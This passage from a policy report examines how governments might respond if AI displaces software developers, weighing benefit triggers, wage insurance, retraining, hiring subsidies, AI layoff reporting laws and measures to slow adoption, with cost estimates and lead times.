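Universities seem to be planning for the later date. Departments in the Taulbee survey lost permanent staff at every rank in 2025, yet they expect to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors next year. Some of that hiring replaces people who left. A department that isn't sure about the date could fill half of its vacancies permanently and the rest on three-year contracts, with slightly higher pay for staff who accept the uncertainty.

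## What governments can prepare

Unlike employers and universities, governments can pay benefits, change taxes and regulate AI. But they are slow, because after a law passes, officials still have to write rules, hire staff and build computer systems before anyone gets help. The table compares eight measures. The lead times for layoff reporting and longer benefits come from recent American experience, and the other lead times are assumptions.

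| Measure | Time to enact and set up | If displacement comes in two years | If it comes in ten years | Cost if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff reporting | 4–10 months after a law passes | Counts the losses but pays nobody | Gives planners a long record | Paperwork |
| Longer unemployment benefit | Days to 4 months after a law passes | Quickest way to get money to people | Useful in any recession on the way | Small, if a trigger controls it |
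| Wage insurance | 1–2 years | Helps if there are lower-paid jobs to take | Helps most people who change occupation | Small, and it may pay for itself |
| Short-time work | 1–2 years, or weeks where a scheme exists | Postpones layoffs | Little needed, since departures do most of the shrinking | Keeps some weak firms going |
| Retraining | 2–3 years | Too late for most | Good, if AI can't do the new job | Courses that few people need |
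| Hiring subsidies | About 1 year | Too small to compete with capable AI | Help newcomers, who lose the most openings | Pays for hires firms would have made anyway |
| Taxes on AI | 1–3 years | Too late to fund much | Can fund the other measures | Slower use of helpful tools |
| Slowing AI | 1–2 years for a national law, longer for a treaty | Moves the date itself | Probably unnecessary for jobs | Years of delayed benefits |

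### Reporting AI layoffs

Connecticut and California joined New York this year in asking employers whether AI caused a layoff. Connecticut's law, signed in June, took effect in October. California's SB 951, signed in September, takes effect in July 2027, Giella reports. It will require employers to tell workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter.

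In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the totals (Sen. Warner's office, 2025). Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June. One of them, Sara Jacobs, says it would also produce data on changes in hiring.

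These laws depend on employers reporting honestly. Almost none have admitted to using AI on New York's notices, which suggests that many won't. A better design would collect facts that an official can check. In its framework for economic policy, Anthropic (2026) suggests measuring how much firms use AI and how productive their workers are. Researchers could then compare jobs at firms that use AI heavily with jobs at firms that use it lightly, without asking employers about their motives.

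### Extending unemployment benefit

American states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that a bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would raise that limit to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. The bill's co-sponsors are all Democrats. An earlier bill would also add weeks automatically as unemployment rises (Sen. Bennet's office, 2025).

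A national unemployment threshold would do little for software engineers. If demand for developers halved in two years, employers would lay off about 698,000 of them. Even if none found other work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. It could go from 4.5% to 4.9%, for example, and Wyden's extra weeks of benefits would never start.

Paying the money quickly is also hard. In March 2020 Congress created three emergency benefit programmes. States took an average of 25 days to make the first payment of a $600 weekly supplement, 38 days for a programme covering the self-employed, and 50 days for 13 extra weeks of benefit, according to the Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021). The quickest launch took 3 days and the slowest 111. Ohio needed more than 70 days to process nearly half of its first payments, the Pandemic Response Accountability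 Committee found.

Old computer systems and staff shortages caused much of the delay in paying unemployment benefits. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, studied six states where new unemployment claims in spring 2020 were about 10 to 25 times higher than a year earlier. Arizona normally spent six to eight weeks training the staff who decide claims. Minnesota officials used a federal staffing formula to calculate that they needed about 4,000 people, which they considered impractical.

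Layoffs of developers alone would not overwhelm state unemployment systems as in 2020. Layoffs of 349,000 developers a year would average about 6,700 a week, while Americans file a little over 200,000 new unemployment claims in an ordinary week. States would struggle only if AI displaced people in many occupations at once. In that case, modern computer systems would matter more than any new benefit, and states would have to start replacing their old systems years in advance.

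### A trigger for software developers

A government could write a rule now that extends unemployment benefits for developers only if their unemployment rate jumps. For example, the rule could compare the average rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months, and add weeks of benefits if the gap reaches a set size.

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule like this for spotting recessions, based on the national unemployment rate rising half a percentage point above its recent low. It works fairly well on past data. It would have signaled a recession in mid-2001, about three months after that year's recession began, and would not have signaled one in 2023, when the rate never rose more than about 0.3 points above its low. But it did signal one in the summer of 2024, and no recession followed.

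Developers are harder to track because the government's household survey reaches too few of them to give a reliable monthly rate. The rates below are therefore invented. They imitate a long slump, like the one after the dot-com crash of 2001, and a mild one, like that during the technology layoffs of 2023, so they test the rule's design rather than its performance on real data.

| Three months ending | Rate, slump like 2001 | Gap above low | Rate, slump like 2023 | Gap above low |
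|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 2.0% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Month 3 | 2.3% | 0.3 | 2.2% | 0.4 |
| Month 6 | 2.8% | 0.8 | 2.4% | 0.6 |
| Month 9 | 3.4% | 1.4 | 2.5% | 0.7 |
| Month 12 | 4.2% | 2.2 | 2.6% | 0.8 |
| Month 15 | 4.8% | 2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5 |

A half-point threshold is reached at month 6 in both slumps. A one-point threshold is never reached in the mild slump, but it isn't reached in the severe one until month 9. Avoiding the false alarm therefore delays the trigger by three months in the severe slump. An engineer who loses a job at the start of that slump runs out of ordinary benefit at month 6, then waits three months for the one-point trigger. If the state needs another 50 days to pay, as in 2020, the wait is nearly five months. The law could fix most of this by back-paying anyone whose benefit ran out in the previous six months.

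Extending unemployment benefits for developers would cost little if AI turned out not to be replacing them. At 2.6% unemployment, about 46,000 developers would be out of work. If a quarter of them used up their ordinary benefit and drew 26 more weeks at an assumed $500 a week, the cost would be about $150 million. The money wouldn't be wasted even if AI had nothing to do with their layoffs, because it would go to people who had been out of work for six months.

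Sampling error is a bigger problem. If the survey reaches about 600 developers a month and 2.5% are unemployed, the estimate rests on 15 people. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, or nearly 0.4 for a three-month average, so chance alone could sometimes produce a one-point gap. Comparing with the lowest recent figure makes false alarms more likely, since the lowest of several noisy figures is probably too low. Crane and Soto's broader group of coders is about 3.6 times as large, which would roughly halve the error. The government could instead use benefit claims by occupation, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims this year have not risen along with unemployment.

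The rule also wouldn't respond to a slow decline. If developer unemployment rises by 0.6 points a year, the gap never reaches one point, although the rate climbs from 2% to 8% in ten years. A second condition, such as any rate above 5%, would start the extra benefits in the sixth year. Neither condition would help a graduate who never gets a first job. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation, so it doesn't count a new graduate as an unemployed developer, and someone with no work history usually can't claim benefits anyway.

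### Lessons from Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has run a programme for people who lose jobs to a change that benefits the country as a whole. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered income support and free training, but workers had to show that trade had caused their layoff. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Congress later loosened the rules, and the approval rate reached 81% in 1980, but the Reagan administration cut it to below 15% within two years. The programme lapsed in 2022.

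Even at its best, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, reached few of the people it was meant to help. Economists estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

An AI version would find it even harder to establish why someone lost a job. Economists with payroll records for millions of people can't cleanly separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and over-hiring, so an official with one layoff notice is unlikely to manage it. Leibenluft proposes better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for those whom AI hits especially hard. The European Union already does some of this. Since 2021, its Globalisation Adjustment Fund has helped pay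 for retraining after large redundancies whatever their cause, including automation. But national governments have to apply case by case, which takes time.

Evaluations of the American programme differ on whether the help worked. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar people who claimed only unemployment benefit. Participants earned less in the first two years, largely because they were in training. Estimates for the fourth year ranged from $3,300 less to about the same. D'Amico and Schochet estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. They cautioned that four years may be too short to see the full return and that trainees finished their courses during a severe recession.

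Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) followed 300,000 workers for ten years. Applications for retraining help were assigned to officials almost at random, and some officials approved far more than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who got it gave up around $10,000 in income while training but earned about $50,000 more over the ten years. By the tenth year, the two groups were earning about the same.

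Hyman's method is more convincing, because people who choose to join a programme differ from those who don't in ways that matching can miss. Under both results, retraining engineers makes more sense if AI replaces them later. Someone who loses money for the first few years after starting a course needs a long stretch of paid work to make it back, and AI might become able to do the new job in that time. If many engineers lost their jobs quickly, the courses would also fill up. D'Amico and Schochet found that there were long waiting lists for training when Congress expanded the programme during the 2009 recession.

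### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The trade programme paid workers aged 50 and over up to half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below that age, using records of 76,500 people. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the payments, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The extra taxes and lower benefit spending more than covered the cost.

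Similar schemes abroad did less well. In Canada, a randomized trial that paid 75% of the gap found modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few people took up a German scheme for workers over 50, who had to apply before starting the new job. These rules are easy to change, so the results are not strong evidence against the idea.

A more serious worry is how wage insurance would work on a large scale. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants were getting a subsidy. Wage insurance also needs lower-paid jobs for people to take. There will be plenty if AI displaces only engineers, but there may not be if it automates most office work.

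The old $10,000 limit is also too low for engineers. A developer who becomes a systems analyst loses about $30,000 a year, so payments covering half of that loss would reach the limit after eight months. Paying the full $10,000 to everyone laid off would cost about $7 billion if demand halved in two years and $1.9 billion if it took ten.

### Short-time work and hiring subsidies

Under short-time work, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme covered about six million workers at its peak in April 2020, and it could expand quickly because it had existed for decades. Anthropic's 2026 framework discusses tax credits for firms that keep their staff. It cites research that found short-time work preserves jobs in a crisis but can also prop up unproductive firms.

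That trade-off depends on whether demand comes back. If AI removed a fifth of developers' work for good, ordinary departures would take about four and a half years to shrink the workforce by that much. Replacing 60% of lost pay until then would cost the state about $63 billion. Laying off that fifth, 344,000 people, would cost them about $65 billion in lost earnings, at 1.4 years' pay each. The scheme would therefore cost almost as much as the harm it prevents, unless some of the work returned or most of the engineers soon moved to other jobs.

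Hiring subsidies target newcomers. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal from the think tank American Compass to pay employers $10,000 a year for each trainee in a structured programme. In the earlier example, a junior engineer costs a firm $90,000 more than they produce over five years, so five years of subsidy would cover more than half of that gap.

Much of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. Suppose employers would take on 82,500 new developers in a year without a subsidy, and the subsidy raises that by 20% to 99,000. The government would then pay $990 million in the first year for 16,500 extra jobs, or $60,000 each. If hiring had already fallen to 20,000 and the subsidy restored 16,500 jobs, the cost would be about $22,000 each. A subsidy that starts only after junior hiring has collapsed is therefore much better value, provided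 that firms still have work for juniors.

### Anthropic's list of policies

Anthropic's 2025 list sorts nine ideas from outside economists and policy experts by how fast AI changes the economy. The company says the ideas aren't necessarily its own positions.

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly any | Grants for training at work; tax breaks for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power lines |
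| Moderate job losses | A version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for AI; taxes on computing power or on AI output |
| Fast change, possibly with dramatic job losses | State investment funds that own shares in AI; value-added tax; new taxes such as a low-rate tax on business wealth |

Anthropic would benefit from faster permits whatever happens to jobs, and it puts that idea in the group for nearly any scenario. It reserves taxes aimed at AI companies for scenarios in which many people have lost work. The company acknowledges that a tax on AI output would reduce its revenue but says the idea deserves serious study. Its financial interest is a reason to question the order of the list more than the ideas themselves, most of which have independent supporters.

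The suggested budget for the AI version of trade assistance is about $700 million a year, adjustable as displacement grows or shrinks. If demand for developers halves over ten years, employers lay off about 19,000 a year and the programme has roughly $37,000 for each. If demand halves in two years, it has about $2,000 for each, even if no workers in other occupations use the programme.

Anthropic's 2026 framework ties measures to unemployment, with tiers at about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. In the 10% tier, Anthropic would support rules that manage the pace of displacement, as long as they bind every firm. Half of software engineering jobs could disappear without moving the country out of the 5% tier. That tier includes wage insurance and tax credits for firms that retain staff. It also includes investment accounts for every American, which Anthropic says must start before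 the disruption is visible. At an assumed return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,100 in two years and $1,630 in ten, so the accounts would help little if AI replaces engineers within two years.

In a related proposal for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy suggest an "AI Bond" that would invest in AI and spread the returns across Britain. It is not government policy.

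### What the next Congress might pass

Many of the bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced this autumn focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Sen. Mark Kelly's office (2026) promoted in September, would tax large technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers.

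Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats then take control of both houses, which improves the chances of Wyden's and Kelly's bills in committee. The bills would still need President Trump's signature and, in the Senate, probably some Republican votes, which are hard to get for a new tax.

The Warner–Hawley reporting bill has better prospects because it costs little and has sponsors from both parties. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Roll Call, 2026) describes another bipartisan push for data in July. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill. But if Congress passes the reporting bill in late 2027 and the Department of Labor needs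 ten months to start, as California does, the first reports will arrive in late 2028, about when engineers would be displaced on a two-year timeline.

### Acting early or waiting for data

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against special measures for AI. If Congress had subsidized radiologists when people expected AI to replace them, it would have spent public money on a group that didn't need it. Nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so the article favors fixing unemployment insurance, which helps people regardless of why they lost their jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that governments should act now despite the same uncertainty.

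These positions are closer than they sound, since both include better unemployment insurance. They differ on measures that take years to build and help only if a particular group loses its jobs. For those measures, the harm from waiting depends on how long they take to build.

If a measure takes three years to set up, a government that starts in January 2027 will be ready by January 2030, and one that waits two years for better data will be ready by January 2032. In the earlier displacement example, the chance that AI has eliminated a fifth of software jobs is 7.5% by January 2030 and 32.5% by January 2032. Waiting adds 25 percentage points to the chance of being too late, or 17.5 if we give some weight to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If being late costs each of 344,000 displaced developers $10,000, it is worth risking up to about $860 million in wasted spending to start in 2027, or $600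 million on the lower figure.

A trigger law costs far less than the limit if nothing happens, and a modern benefit system is useful in any recession. The first year of short-time pay, at $28 billion, is far over the limit, and so is any subsidy for engineering jobs that would have survived without it. A government can enact the rules for these measures early and release the money only when a trigger is met.

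### Policies that move the date

Governments can also speed up or delay displacement. Faster permits for data centres and power lines would probably bring the capability date forward. According to Anthropic's 2025 list, American firms can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face limits on deducting the cost of training staff, which encourages early adoption. Laws that hold a named person responsible for software in banks or hospitals would lengthen the lag between capability and displacement. A pause in training more powerful models would delay the capability date.

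The AI Futures Project's dates assume that governments don't slow AI down, so a ministry that treats them as predictions is ignoring its own choices and those of other governments. It should ask forecasters for a second date that accounts for the policies they expect. If AI advances quickly, visible job losses would probably make voters more willing to support a slowdown, so the two dates may differ most in that case.

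A slower fall in demand for developers would prevent some layoffs, but a later one would not by itself. If demand halved over four years instead of two, layoffs would drop from 698,000 to about 552,000. Avoiding those 146,000 layoffs would be worth about $28 billion to the workers, at 1.4 years' pay each. A government would have to weigh that against two years of more expensive software for everyone else. Economic models differ on that balance, though both Lehr and Restrepo's and Beraja and Zorzi's give more support to slowing firms' adoption of a technology than to slowing its invention.
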